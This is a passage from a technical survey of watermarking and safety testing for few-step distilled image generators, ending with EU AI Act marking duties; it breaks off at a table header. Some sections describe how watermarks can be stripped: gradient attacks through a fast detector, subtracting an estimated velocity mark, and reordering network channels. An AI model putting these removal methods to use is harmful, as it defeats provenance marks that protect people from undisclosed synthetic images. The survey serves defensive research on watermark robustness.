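The detector has z_new and must recover z, so it uses v(z_new) in place of v(z). This works if the step is small enough that the velocity hardly changes.

To see how the error grows with fewer steps, suppose a latent has a single entry and v(z) = 0.5z at every noise level. One generation step from a noise value of 1 gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Reversing it gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, not 1. If the generator and detector both use four steps, the recovered value is 0.94, and with 50 steps it is 0.995.

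The detector can also put its estimate back into the formula to get a better one. In the one-step example, repeating this gives 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.94, approaching 1. But the estimates converge only if the step size times the velocity's sensitivity to the latent is less than 1. Few-step models take large steps, and some students, such as SD3.5 Turbo, are also more sensitive to the latent than their teachers, so repeated correction may fail on them.

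A detector usually has only the picture, so it runs the denoiser with an empty prompt, where a student with built-in guidance is least predictable. Inversion also runs the denoiser on clean or nearly clean pictures, while a four-step student mostly works at high noise levels. The detector therefore depends on predictions that distillation does little to keep accurate.

### Samplers that add fresh noise

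Some samplers add fresh random noise after the first step. A consistency model, for example, can estimate the finished picture, mix that estimate with fresh noise at a lower noise level, and repeat. The example follows one entry of the latent, with a starting noise of 1.2 and noise levels of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Each new latent is (1 − σ) times the estimate plus σ times the fresh noise. The estimates and fresh noise are invented. The last column shows a deterministic sampler that starts from the same noise and estimates 0.4 every time.

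| Step | Latent | Estimate of finished picture | Fresh noise | Next latent | Next latent, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.8 = −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | None | 0.4 (finished) | 0.4 (finished) |

The deterministic latents lie on a straight line from 1.2 to 0.4, which a detector could follow backwards. When the sampler adds fresh noise, the starting value affects the result only through the first estimate. The second latent is already negative, so the sign that would have encoded a bit of Gaussian Shading's message has been lost. Inverting the finished picture may still produce noise that would lead to it, but there is no reason to expect that noise to match the noise the provider drew.

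Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) state in *FARI* that all inversion-based watermarks fail with samplers that add random noise, but they do not test this. The sampler's first estimate of the image might retain some of a broad pattern such as Tree-Ring's, because that estimate sets the picture's layout. A provider could generate the later noise from a secret key to make the run repeatable, but the detector would have to search for the starting noise.

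Some few-step models avoid this problem. A one-step run adds no noise after the start, and many students with more steps use a deterministic sampler, which also adds none. The four-step students in Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, including one distilled from FLUX Dev, use deterministic sampling.

### Students that respond less to the noise

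A student's pictures may depend less on the starting noise than the teacher's, even with a deterministic sampler. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Initial Noise Sensitivity in Text-to-Image Distillation via Geometric Alignment*, measured this by generating pictures from ten fixed seeds and training a classifier to tell which seed each one came from. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last column shows how well a classifier trained on the teacher's pictures did on the student's.

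| Model | Seed identified | Seed identified by the teacher's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 (teacher) | 93.7% | – |
| LADD student | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| TCD (consistency-type) student | 87.3% | 84.5% |
| SD-Turbo | 77.8% | 63.2% |
| SwiftBrush | 52.9% | 45.8% |

The loss varies widely between students. The last column also suggests that some students turn the same starting noise into much the same picture as the teacher does. For these students, a detector might be able to invert the image with the teacher and avoid the student's unreliable predictions. This is less promising for students trained by distribution matching, which does not require the student and teacher to agree on individual pictures.

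Telling ten seeds apart is much easier than recovering thousands of signs, so these percentages do not predict how often a detector would find a watermark. Huang and colleagues' test of layout control is closer to watermarking because it also places a deliberate pattern in the starting noise. They used the pattern to specify where objects should appear, then scored how well the objects matched those positions. The teacher scored 6.6, the LADD student 5.0 and SD-Turbo 3.0, so SD-Turbo's pictures lost much of the layout specified in the noise.

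When a picture responds only weakly to changes in its starting noise, the noise can still be recovered in principle, but damage to the picture causes larger errors in the recovered values. Suppose that changing a noise value by 1 changes the teacher's picture by 0.1 and the student's by 0.05. A compression error of 0.02 in the picture then causes an error of 0.2 in the noise recovered for the teacher and 0.4 for the student.

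Developers can restore some of the student's response to changes in the starting noise. Huang and colleagues add a loss during distillation that makes the student's picture change as the teacher's does when the noise changes slightly. This raised the LADD student's seed identification from 87.6% to 92.4%. Tang and colleagues instead repair a finished student. On a four-step student of SD3 Medium, they replaced only the first step with the teacher's steps over the same range of noise, and the variety among pictures for the same prompt rose from 0.214 to 0.312 on their scale. Replacing more steps added little. They then trained a small adapter for the first step, which raised variety to 0.294 without using the teacher at generation time. Both methods might make watermarks in the starting noise easier to read, but neither group reports a watermark test.

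*TWIST* (2026), a method for making the student's pictures more varied, could also interfere with a watermark. It trains a small network to rotate the low-frequency part of the starting noise before the student uses it. Tree-Ring writes its key in the low frequencies too, so the rotation moves the key if the provider adds it first, and the key overwrites part of the rotated noise if the provider adds it afterwards.

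### What detectors recover

Rectified-flow models, a family of flow-matching models that includes FLUX and SD3.5, can be hard to invert even without step distillation. Umrajkar and Singh tested Tree-Ring on FLUX Dev. With undistorted pictures, the detector found every mark at a 1% false-alarm rate, with or without the prompt. Without the prompt, the average distance to the key was 22.8, well below the 36.95 threshold under which a picture counts as marked. Blurring the pictures raised the average to 37.5 and adding noise raised it to 38.7, so the detector would miss the mark in a typical distorted picture. Knowing the prompt did not help with distorted pictures. Umrajkar and Singh attribute the problem to information lost along rectified flow's straight paths, but FLUX Dev also differs from their comparison model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, in its architecture and text encoder.

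Yang, Fang and colleagues developed FARI, which replaces ordinary inversion with a trained one-step detector. They draw starting noise, generate a picture from it, and distort the picture, for example by cropping or compressing it. They then train a LoRA adapter on the denoiser to predict the original noise from the distorted picture in one pass. The adapter is active only during detection, so the generator's pictures do not change. Training takes about 70 minutes on one A6000 graphics card, and on Stable Diffusion the detector outperforms 50-step inversion after about 20 minutes.

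The table shows their results for three generators. Tree-Ring figures are the percentage of watermarked images detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and Gaussian Shading figures are the percentage of message bits recovered. "Distorted" is the average over nine kinds of damage.

| Generator | Detector (steps) | Tree-Ring, undistorted | Tree-Ring, distorted | Gaussian Shading, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
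| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | Ordinary inversion (50) | 100 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | Ordinary inversion (1) | 100 | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | FARI (1) | 100 | 99.7 | 98.2 |
| SD3.5 Medium, many-step | Ordinary inversion (20) | 95.8 | 16.1 | 91.8 |
| SD3.5 Medium, many-step | FARI (1) | 99.8 | 97.8 | 95.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 1 step | Ordinary inversion (1) | 56.1 | 20.1 | 85.8 |
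| SDXL-Turbo, 1 step | FARI (1) | 99.8 | 85.5 | 95.1 |

Only the SDXL-Turbo rows cover a few-step generator. The other FARI rows show that a one-step detector can read watermarks in pictures made in many steps, which is useful for a platform that scans many pictures but doesn't test whether the watermarks survive distillation.

On SDXL-Turbo, ordinary inversion missed nearly half of the Tree-Ring marks in undistorted pictures and all of them after cropping. The small number of detection steps cannot fully explain this, because one-step inversion found every mark in undistorted pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. FARI recovered nearly all the marks in SDXL-Turbo's undistorted pictures, which means the pictures still contained enough information about the starting noise, but ordinary inversion failed to extract it.

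Some weakness remained after training. With FARI, the detection rate for distorted pictures was 85.5% on SDXL-Turbo, compared with 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and it fell to 68% on SDXL-Turbo after Gaussian blur. SDXL-Turbo was distilled from SDXL rather than Stable Diffusion 2.1, so a test on SDXL would show how much of the gap comes from distillation. Few steps may not explain the whole gap, since ordinary inversion did even worse on distorted pictures from SD3.5 Medium. The Tree-Ring rates are somewhat uncertain, because Yang, Fang and colleagues had 1,000 unmarked pictures and had to extrapolate to a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

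The choice of watermark mattered as much as the detector. Even with ordinary inversion, Gaussian Shading kept 97.6% of its bits on undistorted SDXL-Turbo pictures and 85.8% on distorted ones. For a 256-bit message, matching about 65% of the bits is enough to keep the false-alarm rate below one in a million. If most pictures are close to these averages, a provider could still recognise them as its own without training a new detector. Gaussian Shading repeats the message throughout the noise, which evidently compensates for much of the inversion error.

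Yang, Fang and colleagues also used two sets of few-step weights as detectors, but they generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 50 steps, so this did not test few-step generators. On distorted pictures, one-step inversion found 86.3% of Tree-Ring marks with the original weights and 76.0% with weights from the improved form of distribution matching. Two-step inversion with a consistency adapter found 87.5%. The drop from 86.3% to 76.0% is some evidence that distillation can make a denoiser worse at inversion, at least when it isn't trained for that.

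One-step SDXL-Turbo is an easy case in one respect, because it adds no fresh noise between steps. FARI's result therefore may not hold for a four-step consistency model with a random sampler. It also may not hold for FLUX Schnell, which has a different architecture and takes four steps.

*SERUM* (2026) detects its watermark without inversion. It adds a mark to the starting noise and trains a separate network to recognise the mark's effect in the finished picture, so the detector doesn't need the student's denoiser or have to reverse large steps. The mark must still affect the picture, so fresh noise or a weak response to the starting noise could hide it.

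Fast detection may also help attackers remove a watermark. An attacker with access to the detector can use gradients to find small changes to the picture that hide the pattern. With 50-step inversion, the gradient has to pass through all 50 steps, which takes a lot of memory and time. Yang, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step detector could make this attack much easier, so a provider that trains one for its few-step model has reason to keep the adapter private.

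## Watermarks that a student might learn from its teacher

Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and similar watermarks require the provider to mark the starting noise or the decoder, whichever model does the denoising. A student might also learn a watermark from its teacher during training. Its developer would then get a marked model without extra work, and a company could recognise a student that someone else had distilled from its generator without permission.

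Whether a student can learn its teacher's watermark depends on what it is trained on. A LADD student learns from the teacher's finished pictures, while progressive, consistency and shortcut training use the teacher's predictions at individual steps. A watermark can appear in the pictures but not in those predictions. Tree-Ring, for example, changes the starting noise and leaves the denoiser alone, so a student could learn it only from pictures, not by imitating the denoiser's predictions on ordinary noise.

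### Learning a mark from pictures

A watermark is radioactive if it stays detectable in pictures from a second model trained on marked pictures. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* by training second models on marked pictures and running the original detector on those models' output. The table gives the percentage of pictures detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance alone would produce 1%.

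| Watermark | First model | Second model | First model's pictures | Second model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Pixel-space | Pixel-space | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Tree-Ring | Latent | Pixel-space | 100 | 80.4 |
| Tree-Ring | Latent | Latent | 100 | 1 |
| Stable Signature | Latent | Latent | 100 | 1 |
| Pseudorandom code | Latent | Latent | 100 | 1 |
| Recipe | Latent | Latent | 0.3 | Not tested |

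Recipe, a method by Zhao and colleagues, marks the first model's training pictures, so even the first model has to learn the mark. When both models worked in pixel space, denoising pixels directly, the mark passed to the second model with almost no further loss. Those models generated 32 × 32 pictures and were trained from scratch. The latent models were copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Meintz and colleagues fine-tuned because training from scratch would have cost too much. Even after they fine-tuned a latent model on a single marked picture for 800 epochs, detection stayed at chance.

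Meintz and colleagues attribute the loss of the Recipe mark to the autoencoder, because encoding a marked picture into Stable Diffusion's latent space and decoding it erased the mark before any training. The other three marks survived that test, so they attribute those losses to training itself, in which the model repeatedly adds noise to latents and learns to remove it. Tree-Ring's results support this, since the mark survived when the second model worked on pixels but not when it worked on latents.

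Training on noisy latents can't destroy every watermark, however. Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 1,000 marked pictures from Infinity, a generator that builds pictures from a sequence of bits instead of denoising them. The detector then found the mark in 98.9% of Stable Diffusion's pictures. *SERUM* reports similar results when the marked pictures come from a diffusion model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 5,000 marked pictures for training other models, with these detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate:

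| Model trained on the marked pictures | Training | Pictures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LoRA adapter | 52.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All denoiser weights | 77.1% |
| SANA-0.6B | All denoiser weights | 96.8% |

A model that had memorised its training pictures would reproduce the mark along with them. To limit memorisation, *SERUM* reports results for the version of each model with the lowest loss on unseen pictures. It has no control model trained on unmarked pictures, so it doesn't show how often fine-tuning alone triggers the detector. False alarms were rare on real photographs, however, at 0.24% for one collection and none for another.

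### Why some marks carry over

*SERUM* uses the same pattern A in every picture. The starting noise is

z = √(1 − α) · y + √α · A

where y is fresh random noise and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. Half the variance of the starting noise therefore comes from a pattern that never changes, and the noises behind any two marked pictures have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0. This presumably gives all the pictures something in common that a second model can learn. It also makes them slightly less varied or realistic, with FID rising from 18.43 to 19.24 on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

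The signs of the pseudorandom code change with every picture. A denoiser learns an average over possible clean pictures, so such a mark tends to cancel out. Suppose one entry of the clean latent would be 0.3 without a watermark. If the mark always adds 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the model learns the mark. If it adds 0.1 to half the pictures and subtracts 0.1 from the rest, the average is 0.3 and the mark disappears. At low noise levels, the model may still learn to preserve a mark that is already visible in the latent, but it has no mark to preserve when it generates a new picture.

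Kerner and colleagues' result fits this account. They divide short sequences of bits into a fixed "green" list and a fixed "red" list, then make green sequences slightly more likely throughout the picture. In one test, 57.6% of the sequences in marked pictures were green, compared with 49.7% in unmarked ones. They say the mark survives because the bias is the same in every picture and affects both broad shapes and fine detail. Meintz and colleagues' own watermark for generators of this general type also uses a green list, but the list changes with the preceding part of the picture. That mark did not pass to Stable Diffusion in their single-picture test.

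The explanation is an inference from several experiments, and two of the failed marks fit it less well. Tree-Ring can use one key for many pictures, but the key occupies only a circle in one channel of the noise, while SERUM's pattern covers every channel. Tree-Ring's detector also has to recover the starting noise by inversion, and the second model starts from noise without the key. SERUM's detector looks for the effect of its pattern in the encoded picture, so the second model's starting noise doesn't matter.

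Stable Signature also failed, even though it writes the same message into every picture and its detector needs no inversion. Its mark may consist of fine detail that an ordinary decoder has trouble reproducing. Rebuffi and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained a decoder to imitate watermarked pictures. Bit accuracy on the decoder's own pictures was 51.4%, about chance, when the mark had been added directly to the pixels, compared with 94.4% when it had been added to the latent. Meintz and colleagues' finding that Stable Signature survives the autoencoder is evidence against this explanation, unless they decoded with the marked decoder, which would have written the message again.

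The choice of second model may also matter. Meintz and colleagues fine-tuned the same version of Stable Diffusion that generated the pictures, so the model already fitted them well and had little to learn. SERUM's second models differed from its first. A step-distilled student usually starts from its teacher's weights, which is closer to the setting of Meintz and colleagues, where the marks failed. But distillation changes the student much more than fine-tuning a model on its own pictures does.

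A developer using LADD could have the teacher generate the reference set with SERUM's pattern in the noise, and the student might then produce marked pictures from ordinary noise. The experiments above make this plausible, but they used ordinary fine-tuning of many-step models. LADD's discriminator might be more sensitive to the pattern than an ordinary loss is, or it might fail to detect it.

### Training a mark into the denoiser

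A developer can also teach the mark to the teacher first. Rebuffi and colleagues, whose marked decoder appeared in the previous section, trained the same kind of mark into a diffusion model. Their marking network adds a small change to a latent:

z_marked = z + ε W(z, m)

where m is a 64-bit message, W is the network and ε sets the strength. They marked the latents of the training pictures with one fixed message and continued the diffusion model's ordinary training on them for 100,000 steps. The model then generated marked latents by itself.

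Rebuffi and colleagues call this distillation because the diffusion model learns to do the marking that a separate network would otherwise do. It does not reduce the number of steps, so the result is not evidence that a mark survives step distillation.

The mark transferred almost completely. The detector recovered an average of 94.8% of the bits across various kinds of damage to the pictures, compared with 95.2% when the separate network marked each latent and 96.8% when the decoder wrote the mark. Image quality was slightly better than with either alternative, with an FID of 10.90 against 11.42 for the separate network and 11.48 for the decoder. With no mark, the FID was 10.66.

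This is further evidence that latent diffusion training can preserve a watermark. It also shows that the pattern does not have to be the same in every picture, since W adjusts it to the latent. The pictures share the message and the rule for adding it, and the diffusion model evidently learned that rule.

The mark develops gradually during generation, and most of it can be added late. When Rebuffi and colleagues ran the original model for the early steps and switched to the marked one for only the last few, the detector still recovered most of the bits. A four-step student has no series of small final steps, so its last step has to both finish the picture and add the mark. That may be possible, since the marked latents give it a definite target, but a student with little spare capacity could lose fine parts of the mark first.

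If someone distilled this marked model, the source of the training target would probably affect whether the mark survived, as it does for an erased concept. LADD's reference latents would all contain the mark. ADD's discriminator compares the student's output with real, unmarked pictures, so it could learn to use the mark to identify the student's pictures, and training would then remove it. In progressive distillation, the marked teacher supplies every target, which should preserve the mark even if the real pictures used as starting points are unmarked.

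A watermarked denoiser keeps its watermark when someone replaces the decoder, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that it tends to lose the watermark when fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. SCFM also trains an adapter, though its teacher's predictions might reinforce the watermark.

### A mark in the velocity

Wang (2026), in *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes*, puts the watermark into the teacher's predictions while trying to keep it out of the finished pictures. In Wang's notation, t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the picture, and the velocity points towards the picture. The marked velocity is

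v_marked(x, t) = v(x, t) + a · sin(2πt) · q

where q is a secret direction and a is the strength. The factor sin(2πt), called the carrier, pushes the latent along q during the first half of generation and pushes it back during the second half.

For a 32-bit message, the key contains 32 perpendicular directions, and each bit determines whether q points forwards or backwards along one of them. To read the message, the owner feeds the model many noisy inputs at different times, multiplies each predicted velocity by sin(2πt), and averages the results along each secret direction. Since sin²(2πt) averages ½, half the mark's strength remains in the average. With a = 1.5, each bit contributes 1.5/√32 = 0.27 to the velocity and about 0.13 to the average, and the sign of this contribution gives the bit. Much of the unrelated variation averages out over the 4,096 queries that Wang used in most tests.

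Wang recovered complete 32-bit messages from several image and audio generators, including SD3.5 Medium, with little change in quality. The tests on students used only a small generator for CIFAR-10. They compared the velocity mark with three others:

- A constant velocity mark pushes in the same direction throughout generation.
- A weight mark stores the message in a secret combination of the model's weights, so reading it requires the model file.
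- A trigger mark makes the model produce a particular pattern when generation starts from noise close to a secret point.

Each student had the same architecture as its teacher and trained for 1,000 updates. Some trained to match the teacher's velocities, and others trained on 2,000 of its pictures. All figures are percentages of watermark bits recovered. Random guessing would recover about 50%.

| Model tested | Sine velocity mark | Constant velocity mark | Weight mark | Trigger mark |
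|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on velocities | 100 | 100 | 100 | 59.0 |
| Same, starting from random weights | 100 | Not reported | 44.8 | Not reported |
| Student trained on pictures | 75.8 | 99.9 | 61.5 | 56.1 |
| Student trained on an unmarked model's pictures | 52.1 | 41.9 | 53.1 | 56.3 |
| Marked model after fine-tuning on clean data | 73.3 | 46.1 | 100 | 56.3 |

Both velocity marks passed completely to students that imitated the teacher's velocities. The constant mark also passed to students that learned from the teacher's pictures, because its pushes add up and shift the finished picture. The trigger mark didn't pass to either kind of student, probably because ordinary training inputs rarely come close to the secret noise that activates it.

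The weight mark's perfect score in the first row is misleading. Wang made the marked teacher by modifying a public model, and the student started from the same model. Training the student to match the teacher's velocities apparently changed its weights in much the same way, which reproduced the mark. When Wang started students from random weights, they learned velocities close to the teacher's but showed no more of the weight mark than controls trained on an unmarked teacher. The velocity mark still transferred in full, as expected for a mark in the model's predictions.

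Step-distilled students seldom start from random weights, so a weight mark could survive in them better than that test suggests. A student that starts as a copy of the marked teacher already has the whole message, and Wang's weight mark survived fine-tuning without losing a bit. But a weight mark is easy to remove on purpose. When Wang reordered the network's internal channels without changing its predictions, the weight mark fell to 55% while the velocity mark stayed at 100%.

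### Traces in the finished pictures

Students trained on pictures matched 75.8% of the sine mark's bits, or about 24 of 32, which shows that some of the mark does reach the finished picture. If an unmarked model's bits matched at random, at least 24 would match only about 0.35% of the time, so an owner who accepted partial matches could still have reason to suspect copying.

Most of this trace is a small average difference between marked and unmarked pictures. Wang measured the difference on separate pictures and subtracted it before training more students with three keys. The students' advantage over controls fell from 26.1 percentage points to 2.9, so a provider that wants to trace students trained on its pictures would do better to leave the difference in.

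How much of the mark a student learns also depends on how the owner adds it. When Wang added it by training LoRA adapters and a few selected layers instead of all the weights, the detector recovered 92.1% of the bits from students trained on pictures, but the complete 32-bit message in only 4% of trials. This method disturbed the finished pictures more, which probably explains why more of the mark passed through them to the students.

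The velocity mark would be hard to use in practice. To check a suspected copy, the owner must query its velocity at chosen times, but an ordinary image service returns only pictures. Anyone who has the weights can make these queries, but can also remove the mark without the key. Wang used 16,384 queries to estimate the part of the velocity that follows a sine wave, then subtracted it. Bit recovery fell to 48%, with almost no change in image quality. Wang therefore presents the method as a way to audit models whose users are not trying to defeat it.

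### What fewer steps should do to the velocity mark

Wang's student models learned the velocity at each moment and were not step-distilled. The formula lets us estimate the effect of cutting steps, but the estimate that follows is inferred, not measured.

Suppose a student covers the stretch from time a to time b in one step and has to arrive where the teacher would. Its velocity must then equal the teacher's average velocity over that stretch. If the mark's pushes don't alter the rest of the teacher's prediction, the carrier's average is

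[cos(2πa) − cos(2πb)] / [2π(b − a)]

For a single step from 0 to 1, both cosines are 1 and the average is 0. Over the first half of the path, the average is [1 − (−1)]/π = 2/π, or 0.64, and over the second half it is −0.64. A constant carrier has the same average over any part of the path.

| Student | Sine carrier's average in each step | Constant carrier's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 1 |
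| 2 steps | 0.64, −0.64 | 1 in both |
| 4 steps | 0.64, 0.64, −0.64, −0.64 | 1 in all |
| 8 steps | 0.37, 0.90, 0.90, 0.37, then the same four negative | 1 in all |

A one-step student that matches the teacher's endpoint should therefore lose the sine mark. A two-step student could keep the mark if it is also trained to match the teacher at the halfway point. In progressive distillation, the mark should survive every halving of the step count except the last, from two steps to one.

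LADD compares finished pictures, so it does little to train even a four-step student to reproduce pushes that cancel by the end. The result of distribution matching is harder to predict because it uses the teacher's predictions at many noise levels, and the mark's effects would cancel only if training weighted those levels in the right way.

The owner would also need a different detector. Wang's detector multiplies each velocity by sin(2πt), which is zero at both of a two-step student's times, t = 0 and t = 0.5, so it would detect nothing even if the student had kept the mark perfectly. At a four-step student's times of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it would measure 0.32 of the mark's strength, compared with 0.5 in the teacher. Multiplying by the averages in the table instead would raise the measured strength to 0.41 for both students. Querying at other times would not reliably solve the problem,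 because a student trained at only two or four times may give unreliable predictions in between.

Consistency students could behave differently because they learn to jump from any point straight to the end. A jump that starts at t = 0.75 includes only the last quarter of the carrier, which adds up to a net push of −0.16. In an ordinary run, earlier positive pushes would cancel this. But if the sampler mixes in fresh noise before the final jump, it discards most of the effect of those earlier pushes. The student's pictures could then contain a trace of the mark that is largely absent from the teacher's.

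An owner who expects their model to be distilled into one-step students could use a watermark with a constant carrier, which can pass to a student through either the teacher's velocities or its finished pictures. In Wang's comparison, the constant mark reduced image quality, raising FID by about 5%, while the sine mark left FID unchanged. The constant mark also disappeared when Wang fine-tuned the marked model on clean data.

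In Wang's measurements, the finished picture retained 1.4% of the sine mark's energy and 14.1% of the constant mark's, whereas the formula gives 0% and 100%. The results differ because a push along q changes the latent, and the denoiser responds to the change. The denoiser evidently corrects much of a constant push before the picture is finished. A little of the sine mark remains, so a one-step student might still learn a weak version of it.

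## How few-step models are released and tested

Anyone who downloads a few-step model depends largely on its model card, the page where the developer explains how to run the model and what its risks are. Safety results for the teacher, or for a whole family of models, are a poor substitute for results from the student at the step count people will use.

### What the model cards cover

The table lists five openly released students with their recommended settings and the testing their developers describe. All five run without external guidance.

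| Student | Steps | Many-step counterpart | Testing described |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | SDXL | Human ratings of quality and prompt matching, at 1 and 4 steps |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 4 | SD3.5 Large | Structured evaluations and red-teaming for some harms |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 1 to 4 | Undisclosed | Quality and prompt matching |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 4 | klein 4B Base, 50 steps | Risk evaluation of the FLUX.2 family |
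| Z-Image-Turbo | 8 | Z-Image, 28 to 50 steps | Quality and diversity, compared with Z-Image |

Stability AI's model card *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo* describes "structured evaluations and red-teaming testing for certain harms". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful output. The passage matches the one in the teacher's card, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone red-teamed the four-step student separately. Separate testing matters for this pair because Ziv and Sharif found that Turbo produced nudity more often than its teacher. Stability AI recommends that developers run their own tests and add protections for their particular use.

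Black Forest Labs makes a similarly broad statement in *FLUX.2 klein 4b fp8*, saying that it evaluated and mitigated risks before releasing "the FLUX.2 family of models". That family includes two generators that are very different from a safety tester's point of view. Klein 4B runs for four steps with guidance off, while klein 4B Base runs for 50 steps at a guidance scale of 4.

The newer releases make independent testing easier. Ziv and Sharif could not say what distillation had done to FLUX.1 schnell because its teacher is secret. Black Forest Labs has published klein 4B Base, an undistilled version of klein, and Tongyi-MAI, a research group at Alibaba, says in *Z-Image-Turbo* that the model is a distilled version of the openly available Z-Image. Outsiders can run both models in each pair on the same prompts, though they would need to confirm that klein 4B Base is the exact teacher.

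Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image* recommends the many-step model, rather than the few-step Turbo, for negative prompts and for training adapters. Its comparison table, which *Z Image bucket* reproduces, lists Turbo as having no guidance or negative prompts, being unsuitable for fine-tuning, and having low diversity. A developer who relied on the negative prompt "nudity" with Z-Image would therefore need another protection after switching to Turbo. Erasing a concept from Turbo may also be difficult, since most erasure methods are a form of fine-tuning.

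The example program in Stability AI's *SDXL-Turbo Model Card* loads the model, passes it a prompt and retrieves the image. The one in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1-schnell* card does the same and saves the file. Neither program calls a filter or adds a watermark as a separate step. The software library could still do either internally, but that protection would be optional code rather than part of the weights.

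Stability AI already compares *SDXL-Turbo*'s picture quality at one step and at four, so reporting step counts would not be a new burden. Safety results could be reported the same way, along with the detector, the prompt set and the number of seeds.

### Students made by other people

A student and its teacher can have different makers. For example, Ziv and Sharif distilled FLUX SCFM from Black Forest Labs' FLUX Dev. Such a student can be an acceleration adapter, a small file that users load on top of the original model to run it in a few steps.

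A user may end up running a combination of model and adapter that nobody has tested. The original developer tested the model before the adapter existed. The adapter's maker tried it on one or two models, perhaps checking only picture quality, and the user then loads it onto a customised version. Twenty adapters and 50 customised models give 1,000 combinations. Patel and colleagues' counts showed that the underlying model strongly affects how much nudity appears, so testing an adapter on one model provides little information about how it will behave on others.

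Third parties also alter students after distillation. SceneWorks' *sd3.5-large-turbo-mlx* is a version of Turbo with a compressed denoiser. Its text encoders and image decoder are uncompressed, so a watermark in the decoder would probably survive. But the denoiser now differs from the one that Stability AI and Ziv and Sharif tested.

Licences do little to fill this gap. The terms that SceneWorks passes on allow free commercial use by organisations with less than $1 million in annual revenue and require credit to Stability AI. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo* states that users must also follow the company's acceptable use policy. Black Forest Labs says that FLUX.1 schnell has the Apache 2.0 licence, and ComfyUI Wiki's *Z-Image-Turbo* lists the same licence for Z-Image-Turbo. This general software licence requires people who redistribute a modified version to keep copyright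 notices and state their changes, but it has no terms about filters or watermarks.

A model card can list forbidden uses that the model's licence does not enforce. Black Forest Labs tells users not to make non-consensual intimate imagery with klein, and its list of forbidden uses for schnell also applies to derivatives, which would include students distilled from schnell. But the klein card adds that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. A developer who wants third parties to keep a filter or watermark would have to require it in the licence.

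### Who must mark the pictures in the EU

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The duty falls on the provider of the finished system, not on whoever trained the model inside it. It began on 2 August 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December under Article 111(4), which an amending law called the Digital Omnibus added. Both dates have passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

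The marking duty for a distilled model depends on what its maker releases. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt open-source models that are not complete systems, though the Commission encourages their developers to build in marks. Someone who uploads only a student's weights therefore has no marking duty under Article 50. A company that offers the same weights through a website under its own name does, even if the website is free and the company did not train the model. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, but systems developed and used solely for scientific research are. That exemption should cover a student like FLUX SCFM while it stays in the laboratory.

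The guidelines also treat a company as the provider of a new system if it changes another provider's system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The Commission does not mention distillation, but distillation retrains the denoiser, often on new data, so it seems to fit the example. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

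The new provider may rely on the original developer's watermark, but must be able to show that it complies. Marking and detection are both compulsory, so the watermark must be readable. A provider that used Tree-Ring on SDXL-Turbo would therefore need a trained detector such as FARI. The solution must also withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as is technically feasible. Providers do not have to adopt methods that are still experimental.

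A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Providers who don't sign have to show individually that their measures are adequate.

 

The code generally requires at least two layers of marking for images (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). In practice, these are digitally signed metadata attached to the image file and an invisible watermark. Providers must also offer a detector, usually free of charge, and must make their watermark detection work with other providers' systems by 2 February 2027.

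Distillation affects neither layer if the provider adds both to the finished picture, so a hosted service can comply without any mark in the model's weights. For open-weight models, the first draft of the code called for marks that developers train into the weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version only encourages this, a change that Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes as significant. Developers therefore don't have to rely on marks that may not survive distillation, but a person who runs a distilled model at home may produce entirely unmarked pictures.

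Article 50 does not cover what the pictures may show. The Digital Omnibus bans "nudifier" apps from December 2026 (Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin' to Me*, 2026), but neither rule sets out how to test a distilled model for unsafe output.

### A release procedure

Experiments on few-step models point to specific ways a release can go wrong, most of which take little compute to check. The compute times below use the speeds Cai and colleagues measured on an A100 (0.94 seconds per image for SD3.5 Turbo and about 15 for its teacher) and exclude the time detectors take.

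| Check | Failure it would catch | Approximate cost |
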